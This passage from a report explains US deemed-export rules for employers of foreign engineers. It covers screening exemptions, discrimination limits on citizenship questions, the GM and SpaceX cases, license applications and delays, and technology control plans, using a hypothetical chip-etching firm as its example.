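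Under the eCFR text, nationality does not "in and of itself" bar access, but an employee with substantive contacts in the most heavily restricted countries is presumed to raise a risk of diversion unless DDTC decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for at least five years and give them to the US government on request.

In principle, this is a better test than nationality because it looks at what a person does. A French-born engineer on a Chinese company's payroll would fail it, while a Chinese-born engineer who cut all ties decades ago could pass. But "continuing contact" with "nationals" of a listed country could include a weekly phone call to one's mother, since neither regulation exempts family or sets a number of trips or calls. If an employer reads the definition that strictly, most recent emigrants from China will fail, and the screening will produce much the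 same result as a nationality rule but require much more paperwork.

The exemptions also create an odd difference between foreign and American employers. The Dutch chip maker may be able to clear a Chinese citizen by screening, while the etcher firm in Oregon must apply for a license to show the same person the same technology. Both exemptions depend on a foreign employer that the US government has already authorized, so an American firm cannot use them for its own staff at home. The American firm can use the same screening method, as Just Security recommends to AI developers as part of graduated vetting, but screening doesn't replace a license.

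A newer ITAR exemption lets citizens of Australia or the United Kingdom who also hold another nationality receive classified defense articles if they have a clearance equivalent to US SECRET or above and meet other conditions. In response to a commenter's question, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) confirmed that someone with both US and Australian citizenship could use the exemption.

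### How Japan and Australia define the recipient

When the Deemed Export Advisory Committee reported in 2007, the United States licensed deemed exports but none of its partners did. Japan and Australia now control some transfers inside their own borders, and they define the recipient differently.

Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a firm needs permission to give controlled technology to a non-resident. A foreign citizen normally becomes a resident on starting work at an office in Japan or after six months in the country. This rule did not cover residents who answer to someone abroad, so since May 2022 the trade ministry has also required permission for residents under strong foreign influence. These include people who work under a contract with a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's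 instructions in Japan.

The Japanese rule applies to Japanese citizens too. Sharing technology with a Japanese professor who receives a large stipend from a foreign government may require permission, while sharing it with a Chinese engineer who works only for a Tokyo chip maker may require none. The rule targets the risk of technology leaking abroad more directly than a nationality test would, but a passport doesn't show foreign income, so employers depend heavily on what people disclose.

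Australia stayed closer to the American model. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offense to supply controlled technology to a foreign person within Australia without a permit. Australian citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, and the act also exempts citizens and permanent residents of listed partner countries. Whether a firm needs a permit still depends on the employee's nationality, but the exemption covers many of the foreign staff an Australian firm is likely to employ.

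### What a firm may ask

Section 1324b limits how an American firm may collect the facts it needs to comply with export law. It generally bans employers from discriminating by citizenship status or national origin when they hire, fire or recruit. It also bans "unfair documentary practices", such as demanding particular documents from immigrants to prove that they may work. An exception applies where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires an employer to discriminate. The EAR and the ITAR don't normally trigger this exception, because they contain no hiring requirements.

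The statute's ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring covers only "protected individuals", the category the export rules also use to decide who isn't foreign. An advertisement for "US citizens only" is therefore hard to defend on export grounds, since it turns away green-card holders, refugees and asylees who need no license. Applicants on H-1B visas have less protection. A firm that declines to seek licenses for anyone doesn't violate this ban. But if it rejects Chinese applicants while seeking licenses for Indian ones, it may be discriminating by national origin, which other federal laws also prohibit.

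The Justice Department published guidance for exporters in April 2023 and revised it the next year. The revised version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), accepts that an employer may need to ask about citizenship or immigration status, and may ask for documents, as part of what the department calls an export compliance assessment. The department's main concern is that employers keep this assessment separate from Form I-9, on which every employer records that a new worker has permission to work.

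The two checks are easy to confuse because the same passport can serve for both. But for the I-9, workers choose which documents to show from official lists. An asylee may choose a driver's license and a Social Security card, which show permission to work but not the basis for it. If the personnel office then says it also needs a passport "for export control", the worker may reasonably think the job depends on producing one.

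A firm that follows the guidance could proceed like this:

1. Decide from the job, before looking at the person, whether the work involves controlled technology. If it doesn't, ask nothing.
2. Tell the worker that the questions are for export control and are separate from the I-9.
3. Ask whether the worker belongs to any of the groups that need no license: citizens, US nationals, permanent residents, refugees and asylees. If the answer is yes and the document supports it, stop.
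4. If the answer is no, ask which citizenships and permanent residencies the worker holds and which came last. For ITAR work, ask about former citizenships too.
5. Store the answers separately from the I-9, and write nothing about export control on that form.

The third step prevents the most common mistake, which is asking everyone to list all their nationalities. It also leaves the firm without information it might want. Export law treats a green-card holder like a citizen, so it doesn't help an employer that worries about foreign influence on that person.

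### General Motors and SpaceX

According to the Justice Department's April 2023 *Settlement Agreement* with General Motors, the department concluded that the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment until at least September 2021. The passport served no export-control purpose, because a permanent resident's other nationality makes no difference under either regime. The requirement was also an obstacle, since a permanent resident's passport may have expired years ago, and renewing it can mean applying to a government he or she had good reason to leave.

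The department also concluded that from July 2019 to May 2021 GM had combined its export check with the I-9 process and demanded unnecessary documents from new employees who were not citizens. GM denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on it. The company paid $365,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. It also had to assign different employees to answer questions about each process and send the department data on its I-9 forms every six months.

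After the settlement, the law firm Pillsbury told exporters that anti-discrimination law limits what they can do in hiring to comply with export rules, and urged them to adopt policies that meet both sets of duties. Exporters have some reason to find this frustrating, because the government can penalize them for a single release to the wrong person. That gives them an incentive to collect more proof than they need.

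The Justice Department went further in its August 2023 case against SpaceX, the rocket company, alleging that from September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX had said in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department pointed out that SpaceX recruits cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers, and that the jobs at issue included some that did not require advanced degrees.

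SpaceX denied the allegations. It said that it had hired hundreds of noncitizens and that export law strictly limited whom it could employ, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had also blamed federal restrictions on sharing national security technology. This reading of export law was wrong about refugees and asylees, whom both regimes treat like citizens.

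The case never reached that question. SpaceX sued in a Texas federal court, arguing that the Justice Department's administrative judges held office unconstitutionally. In November 2023 Judge Rolando Olvera halted the administrative case after finding that SpaceX would probably succeed on one of its claims, which concerned the attorney general's power to review the judges' decisions.

In February 2025 the Justice Department dropped the case. According to OCAHO (2025), the office within the department that hears such complaints, the court lifted its order for 30 days so that the department could file for dismissal "with prejudice", which bars it from bringing the same claims again. The Texas court closed SpaceX's own suit on March 3, 2025.

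No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so an exporter would be taking a risk if it treated the outcome as permission to exclude refugees and asylees. The dismissal did not change section 1324b, a later administration may enforce it more vigorously, and rejected applicants can file their own charges. But the Texas ruling may encourage other employers to challenge the administrative judges instead of settling as GM did.

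### The export certification on the visa petition

For many foreign employees, a firm has to decide whether it needs an export license before the person starts work. Form I-129 is the petition an employer files to bring in or keep a temporary worker, including one on an H-1B. As Buchalter explains, the employer must certify on the form either that it needs no license to release its technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the technology until it has the license.

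The etcher firm can sign honestly only if it has already classified the technology for the job and worked out the engineer's destination country. An immigration lawyer often prepares the form and may know little about plasma etchers. If the lawyer ticks "no license required" out of habit and the engineer later reads a 3E001 recipe, the firm has made an unlicensed export and a false statement to the government. Buchalter therefore advises employers to bring in export specialists before they file.

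The certification doesn't cover every foreign employee. A foreign graduate working on a student visa doesn't need an I-129, so nothing in the immigration process prompts the employer to check, although the deemed export rule still applies. The form also describes the job only as of the filing date. If the etcher firm hires an engineer to work on uncontrolled machines and moves that engineer to the new model a year later, the firm has to repeat the analysis without waiting for a new petition.

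### Background checks in California

A firm may want to know more than an employee's nationality, especially if it copies the substantive-contacts test. It might hire an outside investigator to look into a candidate's business interests in China or links to a foreign military university. In California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates the investigator's report. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry to the candidate in writing, get written authorization, and let the candidate request a copy.

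These rules work for ordinary background checks but poorly for counterintelligence. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the rules can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. Lyons objected to sharing a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service could learn from it what investigators had found and what they had missed.

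The right to a copy protects innocent candidates, though, because this kind of check is prone to error. An investigator who searches Chinese corporate records for a common name may easily find the wrong person, and a candidate who never saw the report could lose the job without a chance to point out the mistake. The law also covers only reports that an employer gets from a third party for employment purposes, so a firm can still ask candidates directly about their foreign ties, within the limits of discrimination law.

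Just Security proposes two remedies. The federal government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself, keep the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists help with personnel vetting as one form that government partnerships with AI companies may take. Congress could also override ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave those laws in force for everyone else.

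Government vetting would avoid tipping off a spy, and agencies have records that no private investigator can get. But if an agency gave only a recommendation, without its evidence, the employer could not judge that evidence and the employee could not respond to it. A narrow override has the same weakness unless Congress adds another way to correct mistakes, such as a review by an official who can see the file.

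## Obtaining a license for an employee

Once a firm knows its technology's ECCN and its employee's country, it can look up whether it needs a license. Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives the reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or regional stability. The Commerce Country Chart, a table in the EAR, has a row for each country and a column for each reason. If the employee's country has a mark in the column for any of the technology's reasons for control, the firm needs a license unless an exception applies.

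Most 3E001 technology has a national security control that applies to every country except Canada, so the etcher firm can usually show its civilian recipes to the Iranian-born engineer with Canadian citizenship. For a British, Indian or Chinese engineer, it has to check whether a license exception applies.

License Exception TSR, in § 740.6 of the EAR, covers much of this technology for nationals of many countries, including Britain and India. The recipient must first promise in writing not to pass the technology on to restricted countries. In September 2024 BIS created another exception, IEC, for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same items, as described in Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024). Neither these exceptions nor any comparable one covers Chinese nationals.

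Until 2020, some Chinese employees could receive controlled technology under License Exception CIV, which was for civilian users in China and certain other countries. When BIS planned to remove the exception, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) asked the agency to handle deemed exports in a separate proposed rule. The association argued that the reasons for restricting exports to China did not apply to people who were, by definition, not in China and who mostly worked for American companies. BIS removed the exception in June 2020.

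### The exclusion for advanced chip technology

Some of BIS's strictest controls on China do not apply to deemed exports. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. It presumes it will deny applications to send the newly listed items there. But the license requirements in § 742.6(a)(6), which also cover related technology and source code, exclude deemed exports. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), American companies can therefore release this technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license.

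This exclusion departs from the usual test for deemed exports. BIS made it after discussions with the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared it. Officials judged that access to foreign talent helped national security more than the risk of leaks hurt it. They also pointed out that companies have their own reasons to guard the technology, since a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution.

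The Inspector General did not dispute that judgment but objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls without checking whether they worked. BIS then asked for public comments, which mostly supported the exclusion. Commenters warned that a license requirement would hurt recruitment and force companies to remove experienced employees from their work. BIS kept the exclusion and, citing the comments, at first declined to write a plan to reduce the risk of leaks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) replied that the comments had mostly addressed whether to exclude deemed exports, and that BIS had never asked about such a plan. This criticism is fair, because a firm can keep its staff while someone checks its safeguards. In August 2024 BIS agreed to take further steps and said it would do more outreach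 to the companies concerned.

The exclusion has two limits. If the engineer emails the technology to China, that is still an ordinary export and requires a license. The exclusion removes only the requirements of the newer controls, so an employer still needs a license to share technology with a Chinese engineer if an older national security control also covers it.

The etcher firm therefore has to check which paragraph of 3B001 describes its machine. If the machine is on the list only because of the newer controls, a Chinese engineer may be able to work on it without a license. Suppose the older control applies to its technology, so the firm has to apply for a license.

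### The 2024 general license

BIS took a different approach to some technology in its September 2024 rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies*, which covers quantum computing, 3D printing and semiconductor items. The semiconductor items include technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. The rule added 18 ECCNs and exclusions for deemed exports, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies*.

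For quantum and gate-all-around technology, BIS also used a general license, a standing permission that a firm can use without applying. It lets existing foreign staff keep working with newly controlled technology but requires the employer to report to BIS. These reports give BIS some record of access, whereas under the 2022 exclusion it may never learn that a Chinese engineer has access. The general license may not cover people hired later.

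BIS published the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, and asked for comments on the impact of the rule's deemed export requirements. In *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association said several provisions on gate-all-around technology were unclear and asked BIS to explain them in published answers or revise them in a final rule.

BIS changed the advanced-chip controls again on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, which concern data centers that serve Chinese companies, exports of advanced chips to additional countries, checks by chip manufacturers, and the repeal of most of a January 2025 rule on AI exports. The list mentions no change to the 2022 exclusion or the 2024 general license, but an employer that relies on either should still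 check the amended regulations, because the new rule covers many of the same items.

### Writing the application

In its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for a standard form, a letter of explanation and a résumé. The guidelines are old and cite § 734.2(b), which BIS replaced in 2016. A BIS page cites the current sections, mainly § 734.13 and § 734.15, in a new introduction but repeats the old text below it. Firms can use the guidelines to decide what to send but should take their definitions from the current regulation.

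The résumé is much more detailed than one for a job application. It must include:

- place of birth and any other citizenships
- every college attended, with dates and addresses
- every job since graduation, in order, with the tasks performed and skills acquired
- any military service, with dates, places, rank and activities

BIS uses the employee's history to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone else, and it wants an explanation for any gaps. If an engineer spent eight months caring for a parent in Chengdu, the application should say so, because an unexplained gap is likely to delay it. The firm can also add a section on special considerations, such as skills that few other candidates have.

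Asking every applicant for much of this information would be risky for an employer because of anti-discrimination rules. The firm should collect it only after it has determined that the person needs a license and decided to apply for one.

The letter of explanation identifies the employee by passport number, home and US addresses, and visa details. It lists every site where the employee will work, including any planned transfers, and describes the technology by ECCN. It explains how the firm will release the technology and what the employee will use it for, and it describes the firm's technology control plan. The letter also covers whether comparable technology is available abroad, but "N/A" is enough for that item.

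According to BIS, the critical part of the letter is the description of the technology and the job. A reviewer would learn very little from a job title like "Process engineer, etching." The etcher firm might write that the engineer will adjust gas flow and power settings for one etching step on the new machine, working with a team of six in the Oregon development laboratory. It could add that the engineer will not have access to the procedure for coating the chamber walls or to the control software's source code.

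The firm needs to choose this scope carefully, because the license will allow only the minimum access needed for the role described in the application. The firm will have to go back to the government when the engineer's work changes if the description is too narrow, but reviewers may see more risk than the job involves if it is too broad. A practical approach is to describe the work the firm expects over the next two years and leave out anything colleagues can handle.

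The firm must also state the end use on the form in one sentence, and BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not enough. For the value of the export, the firm normally enters $1 per employee.

### How the agencies decide

BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it meets three conditions:

1. The licensing policy for the technology allows approval for the employee's home country.
2. There is no unacceptable risk that the technology will go to unauthorized users or uses.
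3. The firm agrees to the license conditions.

The employee's personal history matters mainly for the second condition. It does little to satisfy the first, so even an engineer with an excellent record will have trouble getting a license if BIS's policy is to refuse exports of the same technology to China.

A licensing officer checks that the application is complete, validates the names and addresses, confirms the ECCN and reviews the proposed use and user. The officer also considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff, consults the other agencies and gets a senior colleague to sign off. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined a sample of 76 approved applications for exports to China from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found that none was contrary to the EAR.

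The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can all review applications, on a timetable described in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. BIS has nine days for its initial review, after which it may refer the application to the other agencies. They then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting certain periods, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

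Few cases go that far. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and sent 45 to the senior committee, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. BIS processed almost 38,000 applications that year.

### Living with the conditions

The standard license conditions limit the employee's access to what the job requires, cap the license at two years, and call for a signed certification. They also require the firm to give BIS a copy of its procedures for enforcing the limits.

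A deemed export license lasts two years, while other BIS licenses generally last four, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). The license also depends on the employee keeping a valid visa and following the visa's work restrictions. A firm may therefore need several licenses for the same engineer before the engineer gets a green card, which ends the requirement.

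BIS's published conditions for chip technology are too narrow for some jobs. They allow access to manufacturing process technology only as far as chip designers need it to coordinate with process engineers. They also exclude compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide and limit work on computers above a very low performance threshold. A process engineer at the etcher firm could hardly do the job under those conditions. BIS may set other conditions, so the firm's letter should explain why this engineer needs process technology and which parts the firm can withhold.

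### Approval rates and processing times

BIS publishes totals for all license applications, most of which do not involve employees. The table combines figures from its annual reports with testimony about China by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as reported in the South China Morning Post.

| Applications | Number processed | Approved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 87.2% | 37 days |
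| China, fiscal 2022 | – | 69.9% | about 77 days |
| All, fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 38 days |
| All, calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | – | 62 days |

Outright denials are rare, at 1.9 percent of the total in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*. BIS returned another 10.8 percent "without action", which it does when it cannot fix a serious deficiency in an application. The approval rate probably overstates a typical firm's chances, since employers likely don't apply for people they expect BIS to refuse. BIS described similar behavior when explaining its figures for companies on the Entity List, noting that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, because the licensing policies are public.

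Figures for deemed exports alone are harder to find. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate that the agencies had reviewed 5,064 applications related to China in 2022, including deemed exports. They denied or returned about 26 percent, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*. Kendler did not say how many of the applications were for employees.

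In fiscal 2002, the Bureau approved 777 licenses for China and reported that 40 percent of them, or about 310, were for deemed exports. That share is too old to use as an estimate for today, but it shows that employees once accounted for a large part of China licensing. The Bureau's statistics page has a separate series on deemed export licensing, but it ends in 2022, before the recent delays. The annual totals don't give shares by nationality.

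### The delays of 2025 and 2026

The official average processing time for license applications rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* calls the 2025 average expeditious because it is well below the 90-day limit and the year included a 43-day government shutdown. The report also says the agency has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, so officials would presumably defend some of the extra time as better scrutiny.

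Exporters report much longer reviews. CSIS surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56 percent reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported an average within the legal limit. Respondents complained of "particularly long delays for deemed exports". Several said that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the final stage while staff waited for guidance from the agency's leadership.

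The survey is small, and trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed it. Firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, as CSIS acknowledges. But the official average covers only the applications BIS processed during the year, so an application that has been pending for ten months does not raise the average until BIS decides it. The average also mixes advanced chip technology with many simpler cases. Both figures could therefore be accurate, and an employer seeking a license for a Chinese chip engineer should expect a wait closer to the survey's.

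The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some members' license applications had been pending for one to two years. Of the companies surveyed, 56 percent said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before the current administration. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that BIS had staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and processed about 25 percent fewer licenses.

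None of these sources gives the number of engineers who are waiting. The clearest account of their situation describes an earlier slowdown, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019. According to Lin's summary of that report, *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, approvals that had usually taken a few weeks were taking six to eight months. The slowdown affected hundreds of jobs at chip companies including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries, and employers lost candidates they considered critical.

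### One engineer, from offer to approval

Suppose the etcher firm offers a job involving 3E001 technology to a Chinese citizen who is already in the United States on an H-1B with another company. The candidate has no other citizenship or permanent residency, and no exception or exclusion applies. The firm certifies on the visa petition that it needs a license.

The engineer starts on March 1, the day the firm files its license application. Until the license arrives, the engineer works on an older machine whose technology needs no license for China. If BIS and the other agencies agree but use all of their initial 39 days, the firm could have an answer by about April 9. If they disagree, the decision could take until the 90-day limit on May 30, or later if the clock stops.

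A more realistic estimate comes from the CSIS survey, in which firms that named China as a primary export market reported a median review time of 210 days. That would put the approval on September 27. The estimate is rough because the figure comes from only 20 firms and covers all their licenses.

If the engineer earns $150,000 a year, and benefits and other employment costs add 30 percent, the firm spends $195,000 a year on the engineer, or about $534 a day. The next table shows what the firm spends during waits of different lengths, and how much of that it loses if the engineer's work on the older machine is worth half of what it spends.

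| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Cost of employment | Loss at half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS average, fiscal 2023 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 62 days | BIS average, 2025 | $33,000 | $17,000 |
| 210 days | CSIS median, firms exporting to China | $112,000 | $56,000 |
| 365 days | Low end of the longest waits in the US-China Business Council survey | $195,000 | $98,000 |

A large equipment maker can absorb $56,000, but a startup with ten engineers might not want to. The table also leaves out legal fees and the cost of a late product, which could be far higher than the salary. The firm could save the money by delaying the start date until it has the license, but then the candidate carries the risk and may well take another job.

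When the license arrives, the firm must read the conditions, adjust the engineer's access to match them, give the written briefing and collect the signed certification before the engineer can open the first recipe.

The license expires two years later, on September 27. If the next review also takes 210 days, the firm has to apply again by March 1 of that year, about 17 months after the first approval. If it waits until the last month, the engineer may have to go back to the older machine for half a year.

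## Writing and running a technology control plan

The etcher firm's license covers one Chinese engineer and one etching step. The firm still has to keep that engineer out of the other folders and keep unlicensed colleagues out of all of them. A technology control plan sets out how it will do this.

### When a firm must have a plan

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR requires every firm with controlled technology to write a technology control plan, but an employer applying for a deemed export license needs one. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) include the plan among the documents for every application, and the firm uploads it separately from the letter of explanation. The plan must describe how the firm will keep the licensed technology from other foreign persons who are not authorized to receive it.

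A separate rule, reproduced in the eCFR, covers defense contractors cleared to handle classified information. They need a plan if they employ foreign nationals or host them for long visits, unless the agency that oversees their clearance finds their existing procedures adequate. The plan must cover all export-controlled information, even if it is unclassified. A cleared contractor under foreign ownership also needs a plan if it operates under one of four arrangements that limit the owner's influence. The U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan* page lists these as voting trusts, proxy agreements, special security agreements and security control agreements.

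Some licenses for space and missile exports also require a plan. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon office, must approve it before the company exports anything, according to DTSA's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021).

A plan is voluntary for other firms. ICPA's *Technology Control Plans* (2022), from an association of trade compliance professionals, calls a voluntary plan "just sound business practice". A firm that shares technology under a license exception files no application, so the government doesn't ask for its plan. But the firm can still make an illegal export if a file reaches an employee whom the exception doesn't cover.

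### Management commitment

BIS's first element is a short statement that the firm will follow export law even when this causes delays or loses it business. Clifford Chance's *ITAR Compliance Programs* (2022), a law firm's summary of DDTC's December 2022 guidelines, reports that DDTC expects a senior executive to sign the statement personally. Employees should receive it at least once a year and sign it too, and the firm keeps the signatures as its record.

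Because a statement is easy to sign, DDTC also looks for enough staff and money to run the program. It suggests managers make compliance part of performance reviews and reward employees who report problems. Suppose the etcher firm has promised a customer a recipe by Friday, and the only engineer free to finish it has no license. If the head of engineering can overrule the export officer, the signed statement won't prevent a violation.

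### Physical security

In the physical security element, the company describes its rooms and who may enter them. DTSA asks for a floor plan that marks entrances, card readers and common areas such as restrooms, where even visitors who need an escort may go alone. The company also describes each type of badge and what happens if someone with an escort-required badge is found without an escort. It explains how it will control personal phones and cameras, and where it will put up barriers to keep visitors from seeing equipment they aren't authorized to see.

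Security staff usually run these controls, and door logs and visitor registers provide the record. UMass Amherst's *Security Plans* page provides for periodic review of the access logs for rooms where export-controlled work takes place. These logs can miss people, because a card reader records the card that opened the door but not anyone who followed its owner inside. Escorts also need to know which chamber is sensitive, or they can't reliably keep visitors away from it.

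### Information security

In the plan, the firm records where it stores files containing controlled technology, how it marks them and who can open them. An engineer has to identify these files before the IT department sets the permissions. *Technology Control Plans*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, calls for individual accounts and at least one physical or electronic barrier around controlled information when nobody is directly in charge of it. Staff need approval before they put this information on a laptop or thumb drive. Caltech's *Safeguarding Export Controlled Data* adds monitoring of network traffic to detect data leaving the institute.

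The most useful record is a log of who opened which file and when. BIS does not treat potential access as a release, so a firm that discovers it set a file's permissions incorrectly needs to know whether any foreign person opened the file. A log may allow it to show that none did. As Just Security points out, AI developers would also need to log model inputs and outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is in no stored file.

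File permissions tend to fail when people copy things. An engineer saves a recipe to an open folder to make it easier to find, or a backup loses the restrictions on the original. Conversations bypass the file system, so Michigan State University's plan has a separate section for them, where the project must explain how it will keep discussions in secure areas and among authorized people. DTSA wants companies to warn staff about discussing controlled technology in hotel lobbies, taxis and restaurants.

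### Personnel screening

The firm also needs a list of the people who may use the technology. The export officer keeps the list, and the personnel office supplies each person's status. The list should give the legal basis for each person's access: no license needed, a license exception with the signed assurance on file, or a license with its expiry date.

The University of Pittsburgh and Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* both call for recording the nationality of each person on a project. A private employer should be careful about copying this practice, because discrimination law limits what it may ask green-card holders. For those employees, the plan only needs to record "no license needed."

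Access lists go out of date quickly. A firm with a deemed export license must report to BIS once a year whether the employee's immigration or job status has changed. According to BIS, firms often report "no change" when the documents they filed have expired. A firm can avoid this by entering the visa's expiry date in the access system, so that access ends automatically unless someone renews it.

### Training

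As Clifford Chance explains, DDTC recommends several levels of training, with the basics for all personnel and more for senior managers, people whose jobs involve exports, and the compliance team. The firm should write down who teaches each course and keep dated attendance records.

DTSA wants people trained before they take part in any export activity and recommends repeating the training every six months, with extra sessions after a violation or a change in the license. Its guidelines allow an engineer to ask a foreign partner "How are you meeting my requirement?" but not a leading question that begins "Have you considered", because a suggestion can transfer technology even when phrased as a question. For example, an etching specialist who asks a foreign colleague "Have you considered lowering the pressure in the last ten seconds?" has disclosed a solution.

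Generic training fails because an engineer can pass a quiz on the definition of a deemed export without knowing which of the firm's folders are controlled.

### Self-evaluation

The last of BIS's elements is a regular check that people follow the plan. The firm decides who will check what and how often, then records the findings and any corrections. UMBC, a university in Maryland, has a form for certifying compliance with a plan every year.

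A certificate signed by the person who runs the project is weak evidence, because that person may not know about a problem or may prefer not to report it. DDTC wants regular audits that are "comprehensive, independent, and objective". In a small firm, an accountant from another department could at least compare the access list with the payroll.

Cleared contractors under foreign ownership have less discretion. Under the rule in the eCFR, the overseeing agency meets at least once a year with a security committee of the contractor's board. The committee's chairman also files an annual report that must describe any noncompliance, whether inadvertent or intentional, and what the contractor did about it.

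### What DDTC's guidelines add

DDTC's 63-page guidelines list eight elements, compared with BIS's six. The two lists overlap heavily, and Clifford Chance notes that DDTC's text closely follows compliance guidelines BIS issued in 2017. DDTC's additions, which mostly concern the firm's whole export program, include classification and licensing, recordkeeping, a compliance manual, and a way for employees to report suspected violations anonymously and without retaliation.

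DDTC also asks a firm to assess its risks before it settles on controls. The assessment covers the firm's products, customers, foreign affiliates, foreign employees, security and the regions it exports to, and the firm repeats it as the risks change. Assessing risks first is sensible because a firm that starts with a template may buy card readers for a laboratory when the main weakness is its shared drive.

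The guidelines are not binding. According to *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*, the ITAR largely don't specify the exact security measures a plan needs. The regulations don't expressly require cybersecurity measures either, but DDTC expects firms to protect technical data from intrusion and theft. Clifford Chance predicts that a firm that ignores the guidelines will face more scrutiny, and perhaps higher penalties, if it breaks the rules.

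### Published plans compared

Jefferson Lab's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Plan* (2021) governs foreign nationals at the physics laboratory in Virginia. It is broader than a technology control plan but has the same components. Each foreign national has a host on the staff, who specifies the areas, information and systems the person will use and assigns the training. The host must also know what the person does day to day and report suspicious behavior. A host who goes on leave must name a replacement.

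The laboratory has a good process for ending guests' access. Access lasts at most a year, and ends sooner if the guest's immigration status expires. The system emails the guest before access expires. The host then checks that the guest has returned the badge and that IT has closed the accounts, and staff must record the outcome within 15 days.

At Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, each person has a security plan form listing the facilities, types of information and computer systems they may use. They get a standard badge and need no escort. Jefferson Lab places less trust in people who attend public events without access approval, requiring them to have a trained escort once they leave the general areas. That works for a two-hour tour but would be impractical for a physicist who comes in every day for three years.

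Universities more often write a separate plan for each project. The University of Pittsburgh's plan lists the controlled technologies, sponsors, participants and security measures. For simpler cases, its export control office can send the lead researcher a short acknowledgment form instead. Ohio University's plan covers almost the same items, as well as what happens after the project ends.

Plans have different procedures for when a project ends and when a person's access ends. At Michigan State, controlled material must be returned or destroyed at the end of a project. Cleared contractors must debrief employees who are leaving or no longer need classified information, and must record the debriefing. Departing engineers still know what they have learned, but an exit briefing can remind them of their promise not to pass the technology on without authorization.

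A private firm shouldn't copy the national laboratories' categories. Under Energy Department orders, Jefferson Lab counts everyone who isn't a US citizen as a foreign national, including green-card holders, and applies extra rules to people born in certain countries. The etcher firm has no such orders, and if it treated its green-card holders this way, it could face a discrimination case like the one General Motors faced.

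### Excluding people or partitioning the data

The firm first decides whether to keep unlicensed foreign staff off a controlled project or let them work on the parts that aren't controlled. Exclusion is easy to run because it takes only one list and one locked room, and colleagues can talk freely inside. It suits the etcher firm's military project, because the State Department would refuse a license for the Chinese engineer anyway and most of the files are probably technical data.

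Keeping foreign engineers off the civilian etcher project entirely would waste their skills, because perhaps only a small part of the design is "required" technology. If the firm separates that part, an engineer who is waiting for a license can work on the rest. The University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans* page presents a plan as a way to support international research by making controlled material easy for researchers to identify.

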